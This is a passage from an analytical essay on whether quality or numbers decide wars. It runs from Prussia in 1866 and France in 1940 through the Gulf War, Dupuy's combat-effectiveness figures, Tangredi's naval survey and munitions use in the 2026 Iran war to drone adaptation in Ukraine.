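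Historians still disagree about how much credit Prussia deserves. Geoffrey Wawro, quoted by HistoryNet, blames the "awful ineptitude" of the Austrian staff. Friedrich Engels, writing after the battle, doubted that the Prussian armies could have joined up without the needle gun. The losses at Trautenau support Engels, because the rifle killed Austrians at a high rate even in a battle that Prussian generals lost. But better rifles do not explain why Benedek left his flank open, and Moltke later remarked that nobody had dreamed he would.

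Prussia had lost its lead in rifles by 1870, when France fielded the Chassepot, which had three times the needle gun's range. Prussia still beat France, with better artillery and another fast mobilisation. The settlement with Austria lasted much longer than the lead in rifles. Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, persuaded his king to avoid humiliating Austria, and Prussia took no Austrian land. Austria never regained its position in Germany, and by 1879 it was a German ally. If Prussia had demanded more, it might have had to keep fighting after Austria had bought its own breech-loaders.

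### Germany against France, 1940

Neither side had a clear material advantage in May 1940. Germany had roughly 140 divisions in the west, and France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands together had about as many. The Allies had more tanks and guns, while Germany had more modern aircraft ready at the front. Most German planners expected a long war of attrition. Germany's main advantage was organisation. It concentrated its tanks in ten armoured divisions with radios, motorised infantry and close air support, while the French spread many of theirs among the infantry.

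The first German plan sent the main attack through central Belgium, where the Allies expected it. General Erich von Manstein proposed an alternative, which Hitler adopted in February 1940. One army group would invade the Netherlands and northern Belgium to draw the best Allied divisions north. Seven of the ten armoured divisions would drive through the Ardennes, wooded hills that French commanders thought would slow any large force. They would cross the river Meuse around Sedan and head for the Channel, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

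The plan could have failed at several points. About 40,000 vehicles had to use a few narrow roads, and they sat in traffic jams within range of Allied bombers. The tanks then had to cross a river before French reinforcements arrived. Once across, they would be days ahead of the infantry meant to protect their flanks. German generals were so worried about those flanks that they halted the tanks on 17 May, and a small British counterattack near Arras four days later alarmed them again.

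Allied pilots saw German columns in the Ardennes, but their commanders still expected the main attack further north. On 13 May, after hours of bombing, German troops crossed the Meuse at Sedan against poorly trained reservists with few anti-tank guns. They covered about 150 miles in a week and reached the Channel on 20 May. This advance was far faster than the one Allied reserves had contained in March 1918.

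France also had few reserves to send against the Germans. General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, had kept the Seventh Army, with some of his most mobile divisions, near Reims, about 50 miles from Sedan. In March 1940 he reassigned it to the far left of the line, to rush into the Netherlands if Germany attacked, so it was at the wrong end of the front when the Germans crossed the Meuse. Churchill later wrote that he asked Gamelin on 16 May where the strategic reserve was, and that Gamelin replied there was none. France had other spare divisions, but many were behind the Maginot Line, the fortifications on the German border.

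The Seventh Army might not have saved France even if it had been at Reims, because French command was too slow to make good use of the reserves it had. A French armoured division reached the Sedan area on 14 May, when the German bridgehead was still weak, but its corps commander spread the tanks over about 12 miles to guard the roads and postponed the attack. A stronger reserve would still have given the French more chances to correct their mistakes.

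Germany suffered about 156,000 killed, wounded and missing in the campaign. France signed an armistice on 22 June, but Britain refused to make peace, so the wider war continued. The victory over France held for four years, until the Allies landed in Normandy and went on to defeat Germany.

### Israel against its neighbours, 1967 and 1973

The Israeli air strike of 5 June 1967 depended on training and planning more than on better aircraft. Israel sent nearly all of its roughly 200 combat aircraft and kept only 12 to defend the country. The first wave arrived after the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed, while many Egyptian officers were still on their way to work. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm an aircraft in about ten minutes, so each one could attack several times. Israel destroyed some 300 Egyptian aircraft in about three hours.

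Egypt had made the attack much easier. It had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which made war likely, but it left its aircraft without concrete shelters. Its air defence crews had orders to hold their fire because the armed forces' commander, Abdel Hakim Amer, was in the air that morning. On the second day, Amer ordered the army to withdraw from Sinai without a proper plan, and the retreat became a rout. Fewer than 1,000 Israelis died in the war, and Israel captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

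Over the next six years Egypt built shelters for its aircraft and, with Soviet help, a dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles along the Suez Canal. It also trained its infantry to use guided anti-tank missiles. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a joint surprise attack on Israel. Israeli intelligence had seen the preparations but believed Egypt would not start a war until it had better long-range aircraft and missiles.

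The Israelis then suffered heavy losses by sending tanks against the Egyptian positions with too little infantry and artillery. Biddle (1997) points out in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that such charges can lead to heavy losses even against moderately trained infantry. Israel also lost about 100 aircraft, roughly a quarter of its combat air strength. More than 2,500 Israelis died, at least two and a half times as many as in 1967.

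Israel recovered partly because Egyptian tanks advanced beyond the protection of their missiles on 14 October to relieve pressure on Syria. Egypt lost about 250 tanks in the advance. Within two days Israeli troops were crossing the canal, and by the final ceasefire they had surrounded an Egyptian army. Even in 1973, the results depended heavily on the opponent's skill. Biddle cites an Israeli force under General Dan Laner that repelled an attack by an Iraqi armoured division without losing anyone.

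The 1967 and 1973 wars are the closest this section comes to a controlled comparison, because most of the opponents were the same. Israel was still the more skilful side in 1973 and still won on the battlefield, but it no longer had surprise or defenceless airfields to attack. Arab training and equipment had also improved, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to mistakes. Egypt had reduced Israel's advantage enough to make another six-day victory impossible. Israel kept the Golan Heights and the West Bank, which it had captured in 1967, but returned Sinai to Egypt by treaty, withdrawing its last troops in 1982.

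### The Coalition against Iraq, 1991

Iraq placed 26 divisions of conscript infantry along the Saudi border, nine better-quality mechanised divisions behind them and eight divisions of its elite Republican Guard further back. The Coalition bombed them for more than five weeks, then attacked on the ground on 24 February. Marines advanced near the coast while two army corps went round the western end of the Iraqi line and turned toward the Guard. Most of the conscripts surrendered quickly, but the Guard and some of the mechanised divisions fought.

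The Coalition lost 240 dead out of 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Biddle calculates that this was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in 1940. The American VII Corps, which attacked the Republican Guard, destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and 1,224 armoured troop carriers. It lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, a ratio of about 70 to one. The most accurate published forecast of Coalition casualties was three times too high, and most forecasts were more than ten times too high.

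The war was fought over Kuwait's independence, which Kuwait regained and kept, but the rivalry between the United States and Iraq remained unresolved. The National Interest's *America's Success in the Gulf War Forever Changed the World* describes how the United States struggled for twelve years over what to do next before deciding to invade Iraq in 2003.

### Technology, skill and Iraqi errors

Many accounts credit technology, especially in the air. Lewis writes in *The Persian Gulf War* that air power, including army helicopters as well as bombers, won the war. Others emphasise the M1A1 tank, whose thermal sights detected Iraqi vehicles through darkness and blowing sand.

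Biddle replies that the bombing can't explain the low losses, because too many Iraqi vehicles survived it and fought back. By his lowest estimate, 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles resisted VII Corps, while the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Better American tanks don't explain the low losses either. The Marines mostly used 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s usually lose to a highly skilled opposing force that simulates an army with Soviet T-72s.

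Biddle argues that skill alone also cannot fully explain the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War, because the Israelis had a similar skill advantage over their opponents in 1967 and still lost soldiers at more than ten times the rate. He concludes that skill and technology each increased the effect of the other.

His main example is 73 Easting, a battle in a sandstorm on 26 February. One American troop with nine tanks and 12 Bradley armoured vehicles destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The sand that the Iraqis had piled around their tanks marked their positions in the flat desert. Their observation posts gave no warning, and many crews were out of their vehicles when the attack began. The Americans made few errors of their own and hit with 85 percent of their shots.

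In the computer model of this battle, Biddle varied the Americans' equipment and formation as well as the Iraqi errors.

| Iraqi errors | American conditions | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning | As in the real battle | 2 |
| Poor positions only | As in the real battle | about 2 |
| No warning only | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | almost 50 |
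| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Strung-out formation | more than 25 |

In the model, the effects of technology and skill do not simply add together, because the number of vehicles that thermal sights save the Americans depends on how many errors the Iraqis make. Taking away the sights raises American losses by 14 vehicles when the Iraqis make both errors, and by 37 when they make only one. Warning the Iraqis makes almost no difference when the Americans have thermal sights, but raises American losses by 23 vehicles when they do not.

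The run without Iraqi errors matters most for wars between near-peers. The model gives troops American standards of skill unless the researcher adds errors, so this run pits two equally skilled forces against each other, one of them with much better equipment. The better-equipped force lost almost 50 vehicles and destroyed only about 30. This suggests that a big lead in technology is not enough to beat skilled defenders with few losses. The equipment may still have helped, since the better-equipped force was attacking a larger one in prepared positions, which puts any attacker at a disadvantage.

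### Objections to Biddle's account

The political scientist Daryl Press argued in 1997 that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough for a one-sided victory in the 1991 Gulf War. At Burqan, Marines without the most advanced equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which Press took as evidence that skill alone could win. At Wadi al-Batin, M1A1 tanks won at very short range, and Press concluded that even a skilled defender could not have stopped them.

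Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s together scored only four to 11 hits on American tanks, so the Iraqis were hardly skilled defenders. They still destroyed four M1A1s, mainly by hitting the thinner armour on the sides and rear.

Biddle also objected that Press was explaining a different outcome. Biddle wanted to explain why Coalition losses were so low, and he accepts that nobody found the victory itself surprising. This is a fair defence of his theory, but it limits how much his model can explain about quick victories. Losing 50 vehicles in one battle would have shocked the Americans, yet the Coalition had far more forces behind the leading regiment and would very likely still have won.

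Other critics said the theory relied too heavily on one small battle. Thomas Keaney, who thought air power was the main cause, called 73 Easting unrepresentative. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts proposed an alternative explanation, "situation awareness", meaning a better picture of the battlefield. Biddle pointed out that the simulations filled only about eight of his article's 40 pages and that VII Corps had similar results against the rest of the Guard. His historical evidence makes the theory more convincing, but the claim that the effects multiply still depends largely on a computer model of one battle in open desert, which is a narrow basis for predicting wars in towns, forests or mountains.

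### What the air campaign contributed

Press later went further and challenged the importance of the bombing. The blog post *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007) summarises his article *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War and the Future of Warfare* as arguing that the air campaign did not break the Iraqis' morale or seriously damage their ability to move, communicate or supply themselves. By this account, the bombing also did not destroy enough of their equipment to explain the result, since Iraqi defenders still had favourable force ratios when the Coalition routed them.

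The evidence on movement supports Press. About five Iraqi divisions moved into VII Corps' path after the ground war began, and another force reached the Marines at Burqan without significant losses from the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Measure of Airpower* (1998) gives a different account, saying that Iraqi tanks left their positions only twice and that aircraft shot them to pieces both times. The bombing also affected units unevenly. By Biddle's figures, it destroyed about 48 percent of Iraqi tanks overall but less than 24 percent of the Republican Guard's.

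Press is less convincing on morale and equipment. The blog post argues that losing about 40 percent of its armoured vehicles would seriously weaken an army already inferior to its opponent. The front-line conscripts, who had suffered the heaviest bombing, surrendered in large numbers, and Baghdad announced its withdrawal from Kuwait at the end of the second day, before the major battles with the Guard. These conscripts may never have wanted to fight, though, so their surrender is a poor measure of the bombing's effect.

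Air power also helped the ground forces indirectly. Iraqi crews learned that aircraft were targeting their tanks, so they left many tanks empty. At 73 Easting, some crews apparently mistook the first explosions for an air raid and took shelter instead of manning their guns. Keaney, Mahnken and Watts attributed much of Iraq's general incompetence to the bombing, but Biddle notes that the Iraqis had fought almost as badly against Iran, which posed little threat from the air.

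### Whether a quick victory needs an opponent's mistake

In each of these wars the winner destroyed or cut off forces that the loser could not replace in time, and the loser's own decisions had made this easier. One explanation is that even a better army cannot force its opponent into a mistake, so it has to wait for one to exploit.

Hindsight makes this claim hard to test, because analysts who look for mistakes after a defeat will always find some. The winners also made mistakes. The Prussians lost at Trautenau, and the German columns in the Ardennes would have been an excellent target for bombers. The claim is more useful if it is limited to errors that observers could have identified before the battle, such as leaving aircraft unprotected or sending away the main reserve.

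The Gulf War is probably a counterexample, because the Coalition might well have won quickly even without Iraq's errors. Those errors kept Coalition losses low, but forecasters had expected the Coalition to win without foreseeing how badly the Iraqis would fight. Some used Israel's victory of 1967 as their model. Similarly, Poland deployed its army too close to the border in 1939, but a better deployment would hardly have saved it from Germany and the Soviet Union together. The winners in both wars had such a large overall advantage that we can learn little about near-peers from these cases.

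Qualitative superiority can also cause an opponent's mistakes. In June 1982 the Israelis flew drones toward Syrian anti-aircraft batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley to make the crews switch on their radars and fire. They then used the radar signals to help find and destroy most of the batteries in a few hours. A new weapon can also turn a reasonable tactic into a mistake. Attacking in columns had worked for the Austrians against the Danes, and became disastrous only against an enemy with breech-loading rifles.

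Germany's deception in 1940 had a smaller effect. The attack in the north encouraged the Allies to advance into Belgium, but Gamelin had already planned that advance and had moved the Seventh Army two months earlier. The Germans succeeded because they had chosen a plan that exploited what he was likely to do.

Neither of the quick victories over near-peers came from having better weapons of every kind. Austria had better artillery than Prussia, and many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns than German ones. The winners were ahead in mobilisation, tactics or command, although Prussia's needle gun was clearly important in 1866. Two famous wars are too few to establish a rule, especially since a list of successes leaves out near-peer wars that began with a failed attempt at quick victory, as in 1914.

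A serious mistake does not guarantee a quick defeat either. Stalin ignored repeated warnings of the German invasion of June 1941, and his army lost millions of men in the first six months, many of them in encirclements larger than the one in Belgium. But the Soviet Union had enough space to retreat and enough reserves to form new armies, so it was still fighting when the German advance stopped outside Moscow in December.

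## Production and replacement in long wars

A force can inflict more losses than it suffers and still lose a long war, because the outcome also depends on how quickly each side replaces its losses. After 1941, Germany continued to destroy more than it lost in most of its battles with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet army took Berlin in 1945.

### When faster replacement beats a better exchange ratio

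Suppose the better side loses L tanks a month and destroys k enemy tanks for each one it loses. It receives b new tanks a month, and its opponent receives n. Then

monthly change in the better side = b − L

monthly change in its opponent = n − kL

In a hypothetical war, both sides start with 1,000 tanks. The better side loses 100 a month and destroys 200, an exchange ratio of 2:1. It receives 60 new tanks a month and its opponent receives 180, a replacement ratio of 3:1 in the opponent's favor. The better side therefore shrinks by 40 tanks a month and its opponent by 20. After 25 months the better side has no tanks left, while its opponent still has 500.

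Heavier fighting reverses the result, even if the two ratios stay the same. If the better side loses 300 tanks a month and destroys 600, its force shrinks by 240 a month after replacements and its opponent's by 420. The opponent runs out in less than two and a half months, when the better side still has about 430 tanks. If both sides start equal, the opponent lasts longer only if its lead in monthly replacements is larger than the gap in monthly losses. Here that lead is 120 tanks, which covers a gap of 100 but not 300. This gives the better side good reason to force heavy fighting early and its opponent good reason to avoid it.

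The model overstates how well the better side would do in a long war because it keeps the losses fixed. By the 24th month that side has only 40 tanks, which could hardly go on destroying 200 enemy tanks a month. The exchange ratio also tends to fall as novices replace experienced crews. The historian Williamson Murray calculated that the German air force had an average of 2,283 single-engine fighter pilots between January and May 1944, and that 2,262 were killed, wounded or missing in those five months. Their replacements had far less training than the Allied pilots they met.

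### How Dupuy measured German fighting quality

Trevor Dupuy tried to measure how much better German troops were, man for man. In *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (1997), he calculates a theoretical ratio of combat power between two forces from their numbers, weapons and circumstances, such as a defensive position. He then calculates the actual ratio from the result, which he scores by mission, ground and casualties. He divides the actual ratio by the theoretical one to get the relative combat effectiveness value, or CEV.

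Dupuy illustrates the method with the American Civil War battle of Antietam. Lee had 39,000 men against McClellan's 89,000, but Lee was defending, so Dupuy puts Lee's theoretical combat power at 0.71 of McClellan's. The result implies an actual ratio of 1.16, which is 1.63 times the theoretical one.

Dupuy calculated a combat effectiveness value (CEV) of 2.4 for a German armoured corps that attacked for eight days at Kursk in July 1943, meaning that 100 Germans were worth 240 Soviet soldiers with comparable equipment. Every 100 Germans caused 5.15 casualties a day and every 100 Soviet soldiers caused 1.11, a ratio of 4.64. He found that the German CEV against the Western Allies in 1943–45 averaged only about 1.2, with a casualty ratio of about 1.5.

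Dupuy calculates these casualty ratios by dividing each side's casualties by the number of enemy soldiers who inflicted them, which makes an outnumbered army look better than a plain count of losses would. If the Soviets had twice as many men, a ratio of 4.64 would mean about 2.3 Soviet casualties for each German one. His rule of thumb that the casualty ratio is about the square of the CEV also amounts to Lanchester's square law, which fits Kursk badly.

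CEV is also a remainder, so it includes every influence on the result that Dupuy left out or scored wrongly. He attributes Lee's CEV of 1.63 entirely to generalship because he assumes that the troops on both sides were equally good. At Kursk he attributes the remainder to German quality. But the Germans were attacking deep fortifications, so if his formula overstates the advantage of defending, it also overstates German quality. He also rates the Soviet T-34 above any German tank then available, although the Germans had Tigers and Panthers at Kursk, both with better guns and thicker frontal armour.

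John Sloan Brown, an American officer and historian, challenged Dupuy's figures for the West in the journal *Military Affairs* in 1986. He argued that Dupuy had compared too many elite German divisions, such as armoured and parachute units, with ordinary American infantry, and that the formula's weightings favoured the Germans. Dupuy rejected this, and the two argued in print into the following year.

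The Swedish historian Niklas Zetterling, by contrast, used German records to conclude that Dupuy's database overstated German casualties in Italy in 1943, and that the German advantage was therefore larger than Dupuy had calculated. If changing the sample or the casualty records can raise or lower the estimate, an average of 1.2 is too small to be certain about. The estimate for the Eastern Front is much larger and has attracted less criticism, but it rests on fewer battles.

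### Tanks and men around Kursk

Russian military historians under G. F. Krivosheev published figures for how many tanks and self-propelled guns the Soviet Union had, received and lost in each year of the war. The table gives the figures in thousands, and the 1941 row covers only the period from the German invasion in June.

| Year | At the start | Received | Lost | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
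| 1941 | 23 | 6 | 21 | 8 |
| 1942 | 8 | 28 | 15 | 21 |
| 1943 | 21 | 27 | 24 | 24 |
| 1944 | 24 | 35 | 24 | 35 |

The Soviet tank force grew every year from 1942 on, even though it lost more vehicles in 1943 than it had that January. In July and August 1943, the Soviets permanently lost about 6,000 tanks and self-propelled guns in the battles around Kursk. The Germans lost about 1,300 on the whole Eastern Front in those two months, a ratio of more than 4.5 to 1 in Germany's favor.

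Soviet factories built about 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1943, roughly twice as many as German factories. Germany's advantage in the ratio of tank losses was larger than the Soviet advantage in output, and Germany was building more armoured vehicles each month than it was losing in the East. On these figures alone, the German tank force should have maintained its strength against the Soviet force.

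One reason it did not is that permanent losses leave out tanks that are broken or under repair. The Panther, Germany's new medium tank, first fought at Kursk. The Germans sent about 200, of which 184 were ready on 5 July. Only about 40 were running two days later, and by the evening of 10 July just ten were at the front. The army had permanently lost only 25. Another 100 needed repair, 56 because of enemy fire or mines and 44 because of breakdowns. An advancing army can repair most such tanks, but the Germans were soon retreating and had to leave many behind. The rest of German production had to supply Italy and France as well as the East.

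Men were harder to replace than tanks. By late March 1942 the German army in the East had suffered more than 1.1 million casualties, and that May it was about 625,000 men short. David Glantz and Jonathan House's *When Titans Clashed* puts German strength in the East at more than three million in July 1943 and about 2.5 million in October. Soviet strength stayed above six million. Dupuy blames the German defeat at Kursk on Soviet numbers. In his account, the Soviets brought in a whole army group from reserve, and the exhausted Germans had nothing comparable to send.

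### Three accounts of the Allied victory

Mark Harrison, an economic historian, gives most weight to the size of the two coalitions' economies. In *The Economics of World War II*, he estimates that the Allies produced about twice as much as the Axis in 1942 and about three times as much in 1944. He accepts that better German and Japanese forces could win early in the war, but once it became a war of attrition, the Allies could survive mistakes and replace losses that their enemies could not.

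By Harrison's figures, the Soviet economy was smaller than Germany's in 1942 because the Germans had occupied so much Soviet territory. Totals for whole coalitions therefore do not explain how the Soviet Union survived that year. Richard Overy argues in *Why the Allies Won* that victory was not inevitable and that the Allies had to turn their resources into fighting power. In 1942 the Soviet Union made about 8 million tonnes of steel to Germany's 29 million, but it built about 25,000 aircraft to Germany's 15,000. Soviet factories concentrated on long runs of a few simple models. The German armed forces kept asking for design changes, and Overy counts 425 German aircraft models and variants at one point in the war.

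Overy also credits the Allies with better leadership, better use of technology and armies that learned from defeat. These are forms of quality, so the German defeat is not purely a case of numbers beating skill. The Red Army was much better in 1944 than in 1941. His explanation is harder to test than Harrison's, because historians can always find good choices on the winning side.

In *How the War Was Won*, Phillips O'Brien disputes the importance of the land battles. He points out that even at Kursk the Germans lost only a small fraction of the armoured vehicles they built that year, and that aircraft took up far more of German arms production than tanks did. Allied air and sea power stopped much of this equipment from reaching a battle. Bombing and blockade cut the supply of fuel and materials, damaged factories and forced Germany to spend heavily on air defence. Many finished aircraft crashed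 in training or on the way to the front, partly because Germany lacked the fuel to train pilots properly.

O'Brien's account explains the German tank figures well, but it explains the loss of soldiers less well. Most German soldiers killed in battle died on the Eastern Front, and factory output could not replace them. The bombing did its greatest damage in 1944, after Germany had failed at Moscow, Stalingrad and Kursk. Air and sea power probably shortened the war a great deal, but the German army had lost its best chance of winning before they took full effect.

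All three accounts are compatible with the replacement model. Harrison explains how much each side could have produced, Overy explains how much of that potential became useful weapons, and O'Brien explains how many weapons Germany lost before they reached combat. None of these explanations depends on German soldiers having been worse than their opponents.

### Tangredi's survey of naval wars

Navies should depend on production even more than armies, since a fleet has no trenches or hills to hide behind. Sam Tangredi, a retired American naval captain who teaches at the Naval War College, has studied whether bigger fleets beat better ones. Tangredi (2023), in *Bigger Fleets Win*, counts 28 naval wars, of which the larger fleet won 25. In the other three, a smaller fleet won with superior technology:

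- the Byzantine Empire against Vikings, Slavs, Turks and Arabs, until about the year 1000
- Portugal against the Mamluks, the Ottomans and their allies in the Indian Ocean, 1500–1580
- the British East India Company and European states against China, about 1840–1900

Tangredi argues that a technological lead never lasts long, whereas a larger fleet can absorb the first attack, search more of the ocean and replace its losses. His main modern example is the Pacific war. Japan had the Zero fighter and the Long Lance torpedo. Japan and the United States each began the war with eight aircraft carriers, but Japan then built 18 more carriers of all kinds while the United States built 144.

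However, this count cannot show whether technology can make up for numbers, because Tangredi does not say how often a smaller fleet with better technology fought. If one fought in only six of the 28 wars, three victories would be a success rate of half. He also defines superior technology as a capability that determined success in at least one major engagement, so a better weapon that never won a battle does not count.

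His way of selecting wars also favours large fleets. He included a war if naval combat contributed substantially to achieving its strategic objectives, and he defined victory as achieving them, so a war could drop out of the sample if the country that controlled the sea lost on land. The United States, for example, had by far the larger navy in Vietnam and failed to achieve its aims.

It is also unclear how Tangredi coded the wars. He writes that superior strategy and crews decided the wars between fleets of roughly equal size, but 25 and 3 already make 28, so the 25 must include those wars. The survey begins with the Greco-Persian Wars, according to Lendon's (2023) report for CNN. Ancient writers gave the Persians a much larger fleet than the Greeks who beat them at Salamis in 480 BC. Storms had already sunk many Persian ships, which Tangredi would count as luck, but in that case the war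 is not an example of a larger fleet winning. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 is also hard to classify. Russia had the larger navy, but it was divided between distant seas, and Japan could fight it in parts.

The three exceptions also conflict with the claim that technological leads are always short. Portugal kept its lead for about 80 years, and the Europeans in China kept theirs for about 60. Their opponents may not have been near-peers. In that case, the claim could still hold between near-peers, but these cases would be weak evidence about a war between the United States and China.

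Tangredi's footnotes also contain errors. In *Bigger Fleets Win* (2023), a Dupuy Institute blog post about the article, institute director Christopher Lawrence doubts he ever argued that past data make it difficult to validate models of future combat, which is one of the positions Tangredi attributes to the institute. Lawrence thinks analysts should test their models on past battles. This dispute does not affect the count of wars.

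### Why a smaller fleet can win battles

Numerical superiority seems to matter less in single naval battles than in whole wars. Of the 99 naval battles classified in a U.S. Naval Institute article (1937), the weaker force won 43 and the stronger force won 35, while the balance of strength in the other 21 was unclear. The article was a study of aggressive tactics, so it may include too many famous victories against the odds, but its results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that numbers decide each engagement.

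Stephen Biddle and John Severini assembled data on all 573 known surface battles since 1649 involving at least three major ships. According to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, they found that naval battles were quicker and more one-sided than land battles, and that equipment and numbers affected the results more at sea, though how well crews used their equipment still mattered.

Severini and Biddle (2026) compared two night battles from the Solomon Islands campaign. In one, at Savo Island in August 1942, 17 Allied warships faced eight Japanese ones. The Allied ships had over 85 percent more tonnage, and 15 of them carried radar, which the Japanese lacked. The Japanese sank four heavy cruisers, killed more than 1,000 sailors and lost no ships. The Allied commander had split his cruisers into separate groups and left for a conference without telling most of his captains. One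 American captain stopped his own ship from firing back because he could not tell who was shooting at him.

At Cape Saint George in November 1943, five American destroyers met five Japanese destroyers and sank three without losing any. By then each American ship had a combat information centre, a room where the crew combined radar, radio and sonar reports into one picture for the captain. Commander Arleigh Burke had also rehearsed his plan with his captains. Severini and Biddle conclude that training and organisation explain why the result differed from Savo Island, since the technology had changed little. The sides at Cape Saint George were less evenly matched than the ship counts suggest, because three of the Japanese destroyers were carrying troops, but it is hard to explain the result at Savo Island by numbers or equipment.

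Japan still had the better torpedo at the Battle of Cape Saint George, nearly two years after Pearl Harbor, although American crews had by then learned to win with inferior torpedoes. Tangredi's claim that the United States quickly neutralised such advantages is therefore only partly right.

The United States could spend 15 months learning because its shipyards were replacing its losses many times over. Japan won at Savo Island but could not build enough ships to take advantage of the victory. In *The Limits of Naval Technology Alone* (2026), Severini and Biddle accept that China's much greater shipbuilding capacity could be pivotal in a long war. They also expect that the Chinese navy, which has not fought an engagement since 1988, would improve with combat experience, much as the American navy did.

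### Missiles and interceptors in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran is not a near-peer of the United States, which soon destroyed much of Iran's air defences. But the war still shows how quickly a force with excellent weapons can use them up.

Max Boot writes in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that the United States alone struck more than 13,000, but over the 39 days before a ceasefire on 8 April. In those 39 days, American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and about 1,100 JASSMs, which are stealthy air-launched missiles.

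Defending bases and cities used up missiles even faster. The United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriot interceptors in the first 16 days, according to Boot. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War* estimates that the coalition spent about $26 billion on all munitions in that period, and that replacing them will cost more than $50 billion. At least $19 billion of that $26 billion was spent on interceptors, while half a million rounds from anti-aircraft guns cost only about $25 million.

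American forces mostly used guns and air-to-air missiles against the Shahed drones that Iran fired by the thousand. CSIS's analysts say the Americans almost never used Patriots against drones, although the Gulf states may have done so early on. RUSI's contributors mention cases of defenders firing eight Patriots at one drone. A Patriot costs $3.4 million, about 97 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed, and many commentators conclude that Iran could bankrupt its opponents' defences with cheap drones. The gap is smaller for the air-to-air missiles. Some cost about $1 million each, still almost 30 times the price of a Shahed, but letting a drone hit a radar or an oil terminal may cost more.

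The shortage of Patriots is more serious against ballistic missiles, which few other weapons can stop. CSIS estimates, according to Fox News, that American forces alone fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriots in 39 days, or 27 to 37 a day. The manufacturer makes about 600 a year, fewer than two a day, and about half go to allies. By that estimate, American forces were firing Patriots at least 16 times as fast as the manufacturer could make them.

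Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the United States had between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors left by late July, about a third of its pre-war stock. Its stock of THAAD interceptors, which work at higher altitudes, had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) puts Patriot production at 183 a year, though this may include only interceptors for American forces. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, CSIS expects stocks of Patriots, THAAD interceptors and Tomahawks to take three years or more to recover.

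The United States did not run out of missiles, because both sides' use of them fell sharply. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but after a week its drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and its missile launches by 90 percent. Once American forces had destroyed enough Iranian air defences, they could fly closer and drop guided bombs costing under $100,000 each instead of firing JASSM cruise missiles at $2.6 million each. CSIS's analysts concluded in April that the United States had enough munitions to continue the war under any plausible scenario. In July, Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* judged that air defence was still largely successful and that Iranian attacks had not reduced American operations.

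Qualitative superiority thus saved munitions as well as consuming them, but saving them would be much harder against a near-peer. China has strong air defences, so American aircraft would need long-range missiles for longer. It also has thousands of missiles that American interceptors would have to stop. CSIS analysts considered American munitions stocks too small for a war with China even before the fighting with Iran began.

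### Military and political results in Iran

The United States failed to get what it wanted from Iran for reasons other than the missile shortage. Boot notes that the campaign damaged Iran's armed forces but neither toppled the government nor secured the country's stockpile of nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, and caused a global energy crisis. To do this, it only had to keep enough drones and missiles to make shipping dangerous, without winning exchanges with the American navy. Shahed drones are small and easy to hide, so Iran could keep launching them under bombardment.

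The two governments signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but by late July both acknowledged that it had collapsed. In early November, Reuters reported that days of talks with Qatari mediators had produced altered proposals but no breakthrough (*Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end*, 2026).

The war was still unresolved on 7 December 2026, more than nine months after it began. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that negotiations had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. Iran claimed control of the strait. British maritime authorities had recorded six incidents involving tankers in the region since 4 December, five of them attacks. The United States was blockading Iran's ports and expected this to force concessions soon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the blockade would only make the country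 more determined.

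## Adaptation on both sides in Ukraine since 2022

Russia and Ukraine are much closer to near-peers than the United States and Iran are. Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population and began the war with far more aircraft, tanks and guns, but American and European aid has made up part of the difference. Since Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, each army has repeatedly copied or countered the other's new weapons and tactics.

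Ukraine stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv in the spring of 2022, and that autumn it recovered most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. Its offensive in the summer of 2023 failed. Russia then attacked along much of the front and gained ground slowly until 2026, when Ukraine began to take some of it back. Russia still holds about a fifth of the country.

### From radio control to fibre-optic cable

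Small attack drones went through several rounds of countermeasures in four years. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches its camera feed through goggles and steers it into a soldier or vehicle. Ukrainian volunteers began turning racing drones into weapons in 2022, for around $500 each. Russia was making its own in large numbers by the second half of 2023.

Both armies responded with jammers, which broadcast noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot, so the picture often breaks up in the last few seconds. Pilots switched to frequencies that the jammers did not cover, and the other side then built jammers for those frequencies. The six-week learning cycle that CSIS reports is plausible for small changes like these. An American veteran serving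 in the Ukrainian army told Lawfare that after a week away from the front, a soldier's knowledge was about a week out of date.

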